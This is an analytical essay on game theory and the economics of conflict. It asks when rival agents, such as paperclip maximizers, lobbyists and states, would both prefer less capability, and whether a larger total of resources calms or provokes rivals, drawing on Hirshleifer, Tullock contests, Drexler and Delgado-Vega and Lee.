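A proportional cut in capability weakens an agent as well as its rival. If two agents' utilities always add up to the same number and they agree about the probabilities, they can't both want such a cut. If either condition fails, they sometimes can, though in some cases both want more capability instead. What they prefer depends on their attitudes to risk, the resources they would use to fight, and who each expects to win.

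### When one agent gains what the other loses

Suppose the two agents' utilities add up to c in every outcome that could occur, before or after the cut. If both agents use the same probabilities, their expected utilities must also add up to c:

EU(first agent) + EU(second agent) = c

The two agents can't both prefer a cut in capability, because raising both expected utilities would push their sum above c, which is impossible. This holds whether the cut changes who wins, how the agents fight or what the winner can do afterwards. Both agents may still be indifferent to the cut.

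Suppose that the paperclip maximizer and the paperclip minimizer fight over the only factory. The maximizer wins with probability w and then makes K paperclips. If the minimizer wins, it makes none. The maximizer's expected utility is therefore wK, the expected number of paperclips, and the minimizer's is −wK. Cutting both agents' capabilities by the same proportion lowers K but does not change w if the odds depend only on the ratio of their strengths. With w = 0.6 and K = 1,000, a cut that halves K lowers the maximizer's expected utility from 600 to 300 and raises the minimizer's from −600 to −300, so the minimizer would welcome the cut and the maximizer would resist it.

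The minimizer would want K to be smaller even if it were very likely to win. Its best outcome is that nobody makes any paperclips, and a less productive factory brings every other outcome closer to that. This changes if there is already a large stock of paperclips that the minimizer could destroy. Suppose the winner can either add K paperclips to the stock or remove K from it. The expected change is then

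w × K − (1 − w) × K = (2w − 1)K

and whichever machine is more likely to win wants K to be larger. At w = 0.6 and K = 1,000, the maximizer expects to gain 200 paperclips and would lose half of that gain if K were halved. At w = 0.4, the minimizer is the favourite and the maximizer would welcome the cut. If the odds are even, neither cares.

A proportional cut can also change the odds. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that success may depend on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of their ratio. Hirshleifer expects this where there are places to hide, where information is poor or where the winner tires, because the weaker side then need not lose everything. The first agent's chance of winning is

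P(first agent wins) = 1/(1 + exp(k(c₂ − c₁)))

where k sets how much a given difference matters. If k is 0.04 and the agents' strengths are 60 and 40, the stronger wins with probability 0.69. Halving both strengths halves the difference, and the probability falls to 0.60. In a fight over a fixed prize of 100, the cut therefore moves about 9 from the stronger agent's expected share to the weaker one's. The weaker agent has a reason to want less capability in the world, and the stronger has an equal reason to want more.

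### How strict the opposition has to be

This argument needs more than opposite rankings of the outcomes. In 1987 the game theorist Robert Aumann required the players of a strictly competitive game to rank both outcomes and gambles in opposite order, and inferred that their utility functions could be chosen so that their payoffs add up to zero. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found no published proof of this and gave two in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*.

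Their condition concerns mixed strategies, which are rules for choosing at random among actions. Whenever both players change their mixed strategies, either neither player's expected payoff changes, or one rises and the other falls. Adler and colleagues prove that the players' utilities must then be mirror images, apart from the choice of unit and zero point:

u₂ = −a × u₁ + b, with a greater than 0

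If every outcome is plotted with one agent's utility on each axis, the points fall on a straight line that slopes downwards. *Zero sum is a misnomer* recommends this description because rescaling the utilities can change their sum but still leaves the points on a downward-sloping line. Anything that raises one agent's expected utility then lowers the other's, so the impossibility argument applies to every pair of agents whose outcomes fall on such a line.

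The reason is easiest to see if the agents can compare all possible gambles. Suppose the maximizer's utilities run from 0 for no paperclips to 1 for 100, and the minimizer's run from 0 for 100 paperclips to 1 for none. Suppose also that the maximizer is indifferent between 60 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of 100 and a 0.4 chance of none. If the minimizer ranks every gamble in reverse, it must be indifferent too. It values the gamble at 0.4, so it also values 60 paperclips at 0.4, and the two agents' utilities for 60 paperclips add up to 1. The same reasoning works for any other number of paperclips. Adler and colleagues had a harder task, because two players who randomize separately can't produce every possible gamble over the outcomes.

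The minimizer that tolerated 60 paperclips but strongly disliked 100 fails this test because it values 60 at 0.9 on the same scale, although it still ranks 0, 60 and 100 in the opposite order from the maximizer. Howard Raiffa's older definition, from 1953, required opposite rankings only when the players choose their actions without randomizing. The wider class of games this definition covers is the relevant one for the question about capability, because agents with opposite rankings can both dislike the same gamble, such as a fight between them. Adler and colleagues remark that this class is of no interest, and *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* warns that the opposition generally disappears once the players can randomize.

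The theorem also describes a single game with a fixed set of outcomes. Changing everyone's capability creates a different game, and both games can be constant-sum with different constants.

### When both agents dislike risk

Take a worked example in which x is the change in the world's stock of paperclips, in millions. The maximizer and the minimizer are equally likely to win, and the winner changes the stock by K in the direction it prefers. Their utilities are

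maximizer: 1 − exp(−x)

minimizer: 1 − exp(x)

The maximizer likes every increase and the minimizer likes every decrease, so they rank all the outcomes in reverse order. But both are averse to risk. Each additional million in the right direction is worth less to an agent than the million before, and each additional million in the wrong direction hurts more. An agent's expected utility is

½(1 − exp(−K)) + ½(1 − exp(K)) = 1 − cosh K

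where cosh K is the average of exp(K) and exp(−K), which grows as K grows.

| K | Utility if the agent wins | Utility if it loses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.65 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.63 | −1.72 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 0.86 | −6.39 | −2.76 |

Both agents would therefore prefer a world in which the winner can do less. Their utilities add up to −1.09 at K = 1 and −5.52 at K = 2, whoever wins. Each contest is constant-sum, so within it one agent can gain only at the other's expense, but both gain from moving from K = 2 to K = 1. Two agents in a constant-sum contest can therefore still agree on how much the winner should be able to do.

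Each agent still wants more capability for itself and less for its rival, because either change would improve its chances or its prize. It can also want everyone's capability cut by the same proportion.

The result depends on the agents' attitude to risk. If their utilities are x and −x, each expects 0 at every K, and both are indifferent. If they enjoy risk, with utilities of exp(x) − 1 and exp(−x) − 1, each expects +0.54 at K = 1 and +2.76 at K = 2, so both want more capability. A machine whose utility is simply the number of paperclips is indifferent, like the first pair. Risk aversion needs a source, such as a goal that the agent can largely satisfy with a moderate number of paperclips.

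Unequal odds make agreement harder. Suppose the maximizer wins with probability 0.9:

| K | Maximizer's expected utility | Minimizer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −1.48 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −5.66 |

Both would accept a cut in K from 2 to 1. The minimizer would also like a further cut to 0.5, but the maximizer would not, because at that level its likely gain matters more to it than its unlikely loss. With these utilities, a favourite that wins with probability w wants less capability only while K is above ½ ln(w/(1 − w)), which is about 1.1 when w is 0.9. This threshold rises with w, so the more likely the favourite is to win, the higher K must be before it wants a cut.

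Losing must also be worse when everyone is more capable. In the fight over the factory, the maximizer's worst outcome was zero paperclips, however productive the factory was. A larger K improved its best outcome without making its worst one any worse, so the maximizer would want a larger K even if it were extremely averse to risk. Two agents can both prefer less capability if each could use more of it to ruin things by the other's standards, but this is less likely if the winner can only keep the gains.

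Even then, less capability is only a second-best solution. The two machines prefer it because they expect to fight. If they could rely on an agreement to leave the stock of paperclips alone, each would get a utility of 0 whether K was 1 or 2.

### When fighting uses up the prize

Rivals who want the same prize can have a common interest of another kind, because both lose what they spend on the contest. Suppose that capability in Tullock's contest is whatever each rival spends on arms, lobbying or other ways of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, work out what two identical, risk-neutral rivals would do. If the prize is worth R and the rivals spend G₁ and G₂, the first one's expected payoff is

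R × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) − G₁

It should keep spending until one more unit of arms raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit:

R × G₂/(G₁ + G₂)² = 1

Since the rivals are identical, they spend the same amount G, and the condition becomes R/(4G) = 1. Each therefore spends R/4, and together they spend half the value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning R, so its average gain after spending is R/2 − R/4 = R/4.

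For a worked example, let the prize be 100 and consider various changes:

| Situation | Each rival spends | Each rival keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of 100, no limit | 25 | 25 |
| Prize of 100, spending capped at 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Prize of 100, no spending | 0 | 50 |
| Prize of 200, no limit | 50 | 50 |
| Prize of 50, no limit | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The cap leaves both rivals better off because it saves each of them 15 and doesn't change the odds. Each would still break the cap if it could, since the best reply to a rival that spends 10 is to spend about 22. A larger prize also leaves both better off in this model, even though they fight harder for it. Both rivals therefore prefer a world with less contest capability, which only changes who gets what, and more productive capability, which enlarges the prize.

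Complete disarmament would be better still for both, but under Tullock's formula it can't last without enforcement, because the smallest amount of spending wins everything against an unarmed rival. Hirshleifer shows that this depends on the formula. If success depends on the difference in spending, with k at 0.04 and a prize of 100, a rival's first unit of arms raises its expected winnings by no more than the unit costs. Neither rival then has a reason to arm if the other does not, so a cap would not benefit either of them.

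Rivals also both benefit from less decisive weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas raise each side's spending to a power m, so that the first rival's chance of winning is G₁ᵐ/(G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ). When m is small, a large advantage in arms shifts the odds only a little. Each rival spends mR/4, where R is the prize. With a prize of 100, lowering m from 1 to ½ cuts each rival's spending from 25 to 12.5 and raises what each keeps from 25 to 37.5.

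Unlike these changes, a proportional cut in everyone's capability could leave both agents worse off. In a second model from Garfinkel and Skaperdas, each agent divides its resources between arms and production, and the two fight over their combined output. If each starts with 100 units and m is 1, each puts 50 into arms and 50 into production, and expects to get 50, half the combined output. Halving both agents' resources would halve that expected payoff to 25, so both would oppose the cut. Both would support less decisive weapons, because at m = ½ each would put only about 33 units into arms and would expect about 67.

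In the same model, an agent can be worse off when its rival has less. Suppose one agent starts with 120 units and the other with 80. They are equally good at producing things, so at m = 1 both still put 50 into arms, and each still expects 50. If the poorer agent lost 20 units, both would cut their arms to 45, output would fall to 90, and each would expect 45, so the richer agent would lose 5. It would gain no relative strength because the poorer agent devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting, a pattern Hirshleifer named the paradox of power. At m = 1, this result holds only if the poorer agent has more than a third of the richer one's resources.

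All this applies to agents that each see the damage from conflict as a loss, which fully opposed agents need not do. If the paperclip maximizer and minimizer destroy half the world's wire in a war, the maximizer loses the paperclips it could have made from that wire, which is an outcome the minimizer prefers. The damage therefore gives them no common interest in avoiding war. The contest models fit competing goals better than opposed ones. They fit opposed agents only if those agents also care about something that the fighting damages for both, such as their own survival.

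### Why unequal rivals may reject a limit

A limit on contest spending does not always help both rivals if they are unequal, and it does not always reduce the spending. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) showed this for two lobbyists competing for a political favour. Their model is an all-pay auction, in which the lobbyist who spends more always wins and both lose what they spent.

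Suppose the favour is worth 100 to the first lobbyist and 60 to the second. The second will never spend more than 60, so the first can make a profit of about 40 by spending just over 60. It can do equally well by choosing a lower amount at random, and each lobbyist has to randomize because the other would exploit a predictable bid. On average the first spends 30 and the second 18, for a total of 48. The first wins 70 per cent of the time and makes an average profit of 40, while the second breaks even on average.

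| Cap on each lobbyist | Total spending | First lobbyist's profit | Second lobbyist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| 28 | 56 | 22 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 45 | 25 |

With a cap of 28, the first lobbyist can no longer outbid the second decisively, so the second has a reason to compete harder. Both spend the full 28, and each wins half the time. Total spending rises, as it would under any cap between 24 and 30, and the first lobbyist is much worse off. Both gain only if the cap is below 10, because the first lobbyist then saves enough to make up for its lower chance of winning.

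If the favour were worth only 40 to the second lobbyist, the first would not benefit from any cap. It would make an average profit of 60 without one, while an even chance of winning a favour worth 100 is worth only 50, even if lobbying were free. Two lobbyists who valued the favour equally would spend its entire value between them and make no profit on average, so any cap below half that value would help both. In this model, the more evenly matched two rivals are, the more reason they have to agree on a limit.

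Lobbyists often find ways around a cap. Kaplan and Wettstein, in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, mention Ehud Barak's party, which paid a fine of $3.2 million for breaking Israel's campaign finance laws in 1999. They prove that if both lobbyists face the same costs and can exceed the cap by paying more, the cap doesn't change their total costs or their chances of winning, because each lobbyist still chooses how much cost to bear and the one who bears more wins.

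Che and Gale (2006), in a reply with the same title, accept this but show that their original effect returns if the lobbyists have different costs. A skilled fund-raiser relies more on money than its rival does. A limit on donations may force only the fund-raiser to switch to less efficient methods, which narrows its lead and makes the competition fiercer. In other contests too, a rule that applies equally to both sides can take away the stronger side's advantage, so the two sides may disagree about the rule even when both dislike the expense.

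### When the agents disagree about who would win

The impossibility argument assumed that both agents use the same probabilities. Return to the machines whose utilities are x and −x, and let the winner change the stock by 1,000 paperclips. The maximizer thinks it will win with probability p, and the minimizer thinks it will win with probability q. The maximizer expects (2p − 1) × 1,000 and the minimizer expects (2q − 1) × 1,000. If they agree about the odds, p and q add up to 1 and the two expectations cancel out. If they disagree, the expectations need not cancel:

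| Maximizer's estimate of its own chance | Minimizer's estimate of its own chance | Expected utilities | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 200 and −200 | The maximizer wants more capability, the minimizer less |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −200 and −200 | Both want less |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 200 and 200 | Both want more |

Two pessimists would both welcome halving the winner's power, because each would then expect to lose 100 instead of 200, while two optimists would both reject it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list misperception among the traditional explanations for open conflict. Shared optimism can also make both sides want the means of conflict to grow.

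Such agreement is fragile because the two machines can't both be right. Their chances must add up to 1, but the pessimists' estimates add up to 0.8 and the optimists' to 1.2. Whatever the true odds, a cut in capability helps at most one of them. If they pooled their evidence and reached the same estimate, they would disagree about capability again or stop caring about it.

More plausibly, two agents may agree that they are evenly matched today, but each may fear that new technology will favour the other. Suppose they compete for a fixed prize worth 100, and each thinks its chance of winning is 0.5 now but would fall to 0.4 if everyone's capability doubled. Each would expect 50 without the doubling and 40 with it, so both would oppose it. At least one of them must again be mistaken, but it may be very hard to find out which before the technology exists, so the shared preference could last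 a long time.

### A real disagreement about the size of the future

People who want a large, flourishing future and people who put preventing suffering first have different final goals, and they disagree about space settlement. It would multiply both the good and the harm our descendants could do.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars, and with advanced technology each might power 10⁴² computer operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, every century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives. Even if only biological humans counted, the loss would exceed ten trillion potential lives a second. Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living. The conclusion holds for anyone who adds up the value of lives without discounting a life because many others exist or because it comes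 later. For them, value grows in proportion to the resources available, much as it does for the machine that counts paperclips.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, considers only suffering, and in a later revision estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, run detailed simulations of animals or battles, or build AI systems with components that suffer. Tomasik thinks even a civilization determined to relieve suffering on other worlds would probably increase the total, because it would capture far more of each star's energy than planet-bound life does and use it to run many more minds.

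This resembles the fight over the paperclip factory. If the suffering-focused side controlled the settlement project, it could usually hope at best to add almost no suffering, which staying at home would also achieve. If it didn't control the project, suffering would grow with the scale of the settlement. Suppose this side has a 0.2 probability of control, and that if it lacks control, one in a hundred of the K minds settlers could create would suffer terribly. The expected number of suffering minds is 0.8 × K/100, or 0.008K. Halving K would halve that number, which gives the suffering-focused side reason to want less capability. It would also halve the number of flourishing lives the other side hopes for, so that side has reason to want more.

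Capability would be useful to the suffering-focused side if there were a great deal of suffering elsewhere that only settlers could prevent. Tomasik considers the case in which aliens would settle our region of space if humans did not. If alien settlement would cause 1 unit of suffering and settlement guided by human values half a unit, human settlement would reduce expected suffering whenever the chance of aliens coming was above ½. If there were also an even chance that those values would stop guiding the settlement, leaving it as bad as the alien one, its expected suffering would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the chance of aliens coming would have to exceed ¾. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. Part of the disagreement is therefore about facts, and on the remaining 30 per cent of Tomasik's estimate both sides would have reason to favour expansion.

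Both sides would also prefer a future with the same number of happy lives and less misery, so they are not perfectly opposed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. This is a catastrophe for someone who puts suffering first, but for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, it adds only about one unhappy life for every ten billion happy ones. The second person might have to give up very little to avoid it. *Gains from trade through compromise* illustrates this with two value systems that conflict on one dimension and agree on another. For similar reasons, Tomasik recommends bargaining with the supporters of settlement rather than trying to stop them.

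The two sides might even agree on delay. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth waiting more than ten million years, so a person who wants a vast future should put safety well ahead of speed. A suffering-focused person might welcome the same pause. But Bostrom values safety because it makes eventual settlement more likely, and Tomasik expects settlement, on balance, to increase suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk also notes that lowering the risk of extinction makes a future more likely but doesn't reliably make it better. Supporters of settlement can be just as wary of delay for its own sake. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the critic Phil Torres, accepts that risks of suffering belong in the debate but warns that scepticism could postpone or prevent human flourishing in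 space. Both sides can therefore support a particular pause while disagreeing about how much capability should eventually exist.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Do both prefer less total capability? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities add up to the same number at every level of capability, and beliefs are shared | No | One agent's gain is always the other's loss |
| Opposite rankings, even odds, both averse to risk | Yes | More capability must make defeat worse for each agent |
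| Opposite rankings, even odds, both neutral to risk | No, both are indifferent | Gains and losses must be equally large |
| Opposite rankings, even odds, both fond of risk | No, both prefer more | The appeal of a larger victory must outweigh the fear of a larger defeat |
| Equal rivals in a costly contest for a prize | Both want less contest capability and more productive capability | Both must regret what they spend |
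| Unequal rivals in a costly contest | Both may accept a strict limit on spending, but the stronger often loses by a loose one | How far apart the rivals are |
| Opposed and neutral to risk, but each expects to lose | Yes | At least one must be mistaken about the odds |
| Opposed and neutral to risk, but each expects to win | No, both prefer more | At least one must be mistaken about the odds |
| Preventing suffering against a large, flourishing future | Usually not: the first side leans towards less and the second towards more | Whether expansion would prevent more suffering than it caused |

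## Does a larger total make rivals more or less hostile?

A larger total to share gives each of two rivals more to gain by seizing most of it, but also more to lose by trying and failing. Writers therefore disagree about whether growth in the total calms rivals or provokes them.

### A secure share of something enormous

In a 2018 talk, the engineer Eric Drexler considered how competition for resources would change if AI made it possible to produce a thousand times as much. Dividing any given total would still be a zero-sum game. But if one party takes 90 per cent of a total that has grown by half, its rival ends up much worse off than before, whereas after a thousandfold expansion the rival would still be far better off. Drexler argues that half of such a total would be worth nearly as much to the greedy party as 90 per cent, and that trying for 90 per cent risks a conflict that would not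 otherwise happen.

For a worked example, suppose that two agents start with 0.5 units each and that the total is about to grow from 1 to T. An agent can accept half of the new total or try to take 90 per cent of it. If the attempt fails, the agent keeps only its original 0.5. Under logarithmic utility, where every doubling is worth the same, an attempt that succeeds with probability p is worthwhile if

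p × ln(0.9T) + (1 − p) × ln(0.5) > ln(0.5T)

which simplifies to p > ln T / ln(1.8T). Under linear utility, where every unit is worth the same, the condition is p > (T − 1)/(1.8T − 1).

| Growth in the total | Chance of success needed, logarithmic utility | Chance of success needed, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 29% |
| 10-fold | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% | 56% |

An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success would try to seize 90 per cent of the total if the total grew by half, whichever utility it had, but would settle for half of the total if it grew a thousandfold. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success would settle for half in the thousandfold case only if its utility were logarithmic.

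The figures depend heavily on how much the agent loses if it fails. If a failed attempt left it with 10 per cent of the enlarged total instead of its original 0.5, it would need a 73 per cent chance of success under logarithmic utility, however much the total grew. Moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total adds the same logarithmic utility at any size, so growth deters the attempt only if failing means missing out on the growth. A destructive conflict could deter an agent even without much growth. An agent that would lose nine-tenths of what it started with by failing would need an 82 per cent chance of success if the total grew by half.

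Drexler's later essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), qualifies the argument by noting that logarithmic utility treats a rise in income from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, though most people would care far more about the first. This strengthens Drexler's case, because an extra share of a huge total is then worth even less than logarithmic utility implies. The essay adds that many people can use the same information at once, which also gives rivals less reason to fight over resources.

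Two other points weaken the argument. First, some goods are positional, meaning their value lies in having more than other people. Drexler thinks growth can reduce this problem, because the rich could keep their lead while everyone became wealthy by present standards. He accepts, however, that a desire for power over others would remain. Second, a rival could spend its new wealth on weapons. Drexler replies that good enough defences would prevent one party's wealth from threatening another, but he gives no detailed argument that such defences are achievable.

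### Growth that ends in stalemate

Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, two agents own shares s and 1 − s of a pie of size π. In each round, each agent either enlarges the pie by ω or tries to enlarge its own share by κ. If both try for a larger share, the shares stay the same. Growth is permanent, and each agent's payoff in a round is its share multiplied by the size of the pie.

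Suppose the rival is enlarging the pie. An agent that does the same gets s(π + 2ω), while one that grabs gets (s + κ)(π + ω). Grabbing pays more if

π > sω/κ − ω

and the condition is the same if the rival is grabbing too. An extra slice is worth more when the pie is large, but the agent's share of each addition to the pie, sω, never changes. With s = 1/2, κ = 1/16 and ω = 1, agents grab once the pie is larger than 7. If it starts at 0.5, both enlarge it for four rounds, until it reaches 8.5. After that they fight over their shares for ever and the pie stops growing. An agent's payoff in the next round is then:

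| | Rival enlarges the pie | Rival grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enlarges the pie | 5.25 | 4.16 |
| Agent grabs | 5.34 | 4.25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by seizing resources, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both increased the total than if both seized resources.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma that repeats forever, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. The threat is weak here because an agent can always defend a slice it has grabbed, so the worst punishment is a stalemate in which it keeps what it took. As the pie grows, future growth also matters less and less relative to the existing pie. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two agents cannot both keep enlarging a pie above 151, because the amounts each could secure by grabbing first would add up to more than endless cooperation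 could produce. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 1,591.

But patience doesn't help, because agents just below the ceiling know that cooperation is about to end whatever they do. With no future cooperation to protect, they grab too. The same reasoning then applies to agents with a slightly smaller pie, and so on down to a pie of 7, where enlarging the pie is worthwhile for its immediate return alone. In some other models, patience makes matters worse. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that longer time horizons can lead rivals to fight instead of settling.

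If the shares are unequal, the agent with less stops cooperating first. An agent with a quarter of the total starts taking resources for itself when the total passes 3, while one with three-quarters waits until it passes 11. Between those totals, the agent with the larger share keeps increasing the total while the other takes some of it.

Delgado-Vega and Lee offer suggestive evidence. In 1961, when the Kennedy administration brought new resources to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, an American civil rights group, members who disagreed about its direction came into serious conflict. Soule and King studied protest organizations in New York State between 1960 and 1986 and found, contrary to their hypothesis, that tactics linked to competition for resources were more likely when resources were plentiful.

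Delgado-Vega and Lee also describe industries in which firms promoted the whole industry while the market was new and later attacked one another, as fast-food companies did in the early 1980s. The fast-food market was growing slowly by then, which could also explain the attacks, since promoting the whole industry would probably have attracted fewer new customers.

### What separates the two answers

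Drexler's argument depends heavily on the shape of the utility function, but that shape can't explain why Delgado-Vega and Lee reach a different answer. Although their agents have linear utility, the threshold would still be 7 if it were logarithmic, because the agents choose between guaranteed amounts rather than gambles. Any agent that prefers more to less would choose the larger amount.

A more important difference is that Drexler assumes a single decision about an enormous change that everyone foresees. A thousandfold increase could instead arrive as about 17 successive increases of 50 per cent. If the agents bargained over each increase separately, and a failed grab lost them only that step's growth, then under logarithmic utility a grab would need a 41 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile at each step, compared with 92 per cent for the single large increase. Drexler himself warns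 that a series of small decisions is not equivalent to one large one. Delgado-Vega and Lee make the related point that their agents would do better if they could increase the total by more at a time.

A failed grab is also much worse in Drexler's argument, where it can forfeit all the growth and cause great damage. In the pie model, two agents that grab at the same time lose only the growth they might have had. Delgado-Vega and Lee show that growth can continue if conflict destroys enough of the pie and the agents are patient enough, because the threat of punishment then deters them from grabbing.

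If each contribution enlarged the pie by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, the pie's size would no longer affect the comparison. With equal shares and κ = 1/16, agents would have an immediate reason to keep enlarging the pie if each contribution added more than one-seventh to it. Delgado-Vega and Lee doubt that such growth is realistic, citing research on whether new ideas are getting harder to find, but Drexler expects AI to automate research and speed up technological progress.

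Growth in the agents' abilities also has a different effect from growth in the pie. In the pie model, ω is productive capability and κ is contest capability. Doubling ω alone raises the pie size at which fighting starts from 7 to 14, doubling κ alone lowers it to 3, and doubling both lowers it to 6. A proportional increase in everyone's capability would therefore change this threshold only slightly, although the agents would reach it sooner because the pie would grow faster.

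In *Resources, Conflict, and Economic Development in Africa*, Adhvaryu, Fenske and colleagues (2018) argue that natural resources fuel conflict both by giving the winner more to take and by making the fighters stronger. Poverty may also lead to conflict. *Social Conflict and Growth* describes how struggles over income can discourage investment and keep a poor society from growing.

### Relative and absolute gains

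Drexler's reservation about security has a parallel in an old dispute in international relations. Liberal theorists held that states could cooperate without a world government because cooperation makes them better off. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), replied that the liberals had misunderstood why realists think cooperation is difficult. Realists think a state must also consider whether its partner gains more than it does, because the partner may later become an enemy.

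One can express this concern by subtracting something from a state's utility when its rival is ahead:

utility = own wealth − k × (rival's wealth − own wealth)

Suppose the two states have 40 and 60 units. The poorer state's utility is 40 − 20k, so that state would rather have both states' wealth halved if k is greater than 2. The richer state's utility is 60 + 20k, so it would always oppose this. The two utilities add up to 100 whatever k is, and halving both states' wealth lowers the sum to 50, so a proportional cut can't benefit both.

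The same is true if each state cares only about the difference between their gains. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that this turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one. Concern for relative gains can therefore give one side, but not both, a reason to want less for everyone.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two states but shows that it matters much less among several. Suppose each state cares only about how far it is ahead of the average of the others, and two states can make a deal that brings each of them 10. With no other states, the deal is worth nothing to either. With a third state, each partner gains 10 while the average of its two rivals rises by 5, so the deal is worth 5. Among ten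 states, it is worth almost 9. Grieco questioned some of Snidal's assumptions, and Snidal gave a further proof that did not rely on them. The result is weaker where one rival matters far more than the rest, and Snidal allows that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states dominate.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questions whether the two sides disagree about what states want. In Powell's model, states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, not because of their preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, explains this with an analogy from economics. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit whether it is a monopoly or one of many competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market it is in. Similarly,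 a state may watch its rival's gains closely when attack is easy and ignore them when defence is easy.

Powell treats relative advantage as an instrumental goal, and how strongly an agent pursues it depends on how others could use their gains. This seems the best way to read the dispute, except for agents that value superiority for its own sake. On this reading, Drexler's optimism depends on the unproven claim about defence. A rival's strength may matter even if the rival never attacks. Fearon (2018) argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that arms also influence how states resolve disputes, so a state has reason to worry about a rival's growing arsenal in peacetime.

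*A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019) gives an evolutionary reason to expect less rivalry when resources are abundant. Selection favours agents that seek large gains for themselves when free resources are plentiful, because they expand fastest. It favours agents that seek to outdo others when resources are scarce and agents do not live in groups. But a population that keeps expanding will eventually use up the free resources, so the reduction in rivalry may be temporary.

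Some evidence on conflict within countries also suggests that overall growth may not bring peace. *Vote or fight* examines income, voting and civil conflict since 1815 and finds that income per person relative to the world's most productive economies is critical to fighting, while its absolute level is not. If income per person grew by the same proportion in every country, this relative measure would not change. However, it compares a country with the leading economies rather than with its enemies, so it does not directly test the theory of relative gains.

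### The paradox of power

The smaller owner in the pie model, which starts grabbing first, resembles the weaker side in *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991). Poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they devote a larger share of their resources to fighting. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) give Vietnam as an example of a small nation defeating a larger one.

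Hirshleifer acknowledges that the richer side does keep an advantage when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that the power m in the contest formula is high. In the earlier example, where two agents divide 120 and 80 units between arms and production, they end up equal at any m up to 4, including the original case of m = 1. When m is 8, the poorer agent puts all 80 units into arms and the richer puts in about 87. The richer then expects about 22 units and the poorer about 11, both much less than when m is 1.

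*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, raises a more basic objection. In its model, two equally skilled nations fight over an outside prize. If both can afford it, each spends a quarter of the prize's value and they do equally well, however unequal their wealth. According to the notes, the model virtually assumes this result, because wealth does not affect fighting skill. The paradox may disappear where money buys better weapons as well as more of them. For example, if each unit of the richer nation's effort counted three times as much as the poorer's and the prize were worth 100, the richer would expect a net gain of about 56 and the poorer about 6.

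A sudden increase in the prize can also favour the rich. Suppose the two equally skilled nations have 300 and 30 units to spend. If the prize is worth 100, each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. If the prize grows to 750, the poorer nation spends all 30 of its units, while the richer spends 120 and wins four times in five. The richer nation then expects a net gain of 480 and the poorer 120. Both gain from the larger prize, but a windfall on the scale Drexler imagines could make an already rich agent a clear favourite, and abundance deters clear favourites least.

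### Goals that never satiate

A goal is satiable if some finite amount of resources would fully satisfy it. Suppose two agents each need 100 units to achieve their goals, and anything less is useless to them. If only 90 units exist, neither can succeed, so they have nothing to fight over. If there are 150, only one can succeed, so each has reason to fight for the whole. If there are 200, both can have what they need. As the total grows, these agents first gain a reason to fight over resources and then lose it, although either might still fear that the other would attack.

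Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so an agent with it always wants more. A larger total can still make the agent cautious, because each extra unit matters less than the one before. In the example based on Drexler's argument, such an agent with a 90 per cent chance of seizing most of the total would stop trying once the total grew about 200-fold.

The result is different for a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes, if its output rises in proportion to its resources. Even if it lost everything when an attempt failed, a chance of success above 56 per cent would justify trying for 90 per cent of any total instead of accepting half. Growth can even make such a machine more aggressive if fighting uses up a fixed amount of resources. Suppose the original total is 1 unit, and the machine has a 60 per cent chance of winning 90 per cent of the new total, keeps its original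 0.5 units if it fails, and uses up 0.4 units by fighting. If the total grows by half, the attempt is worth only 0.26 units more than an agreed half before subtracting the 0.4 units, so the machine accepts the half. If the total grows a thousandfold, the attempt is worth about 40 units more, so the machine fights.

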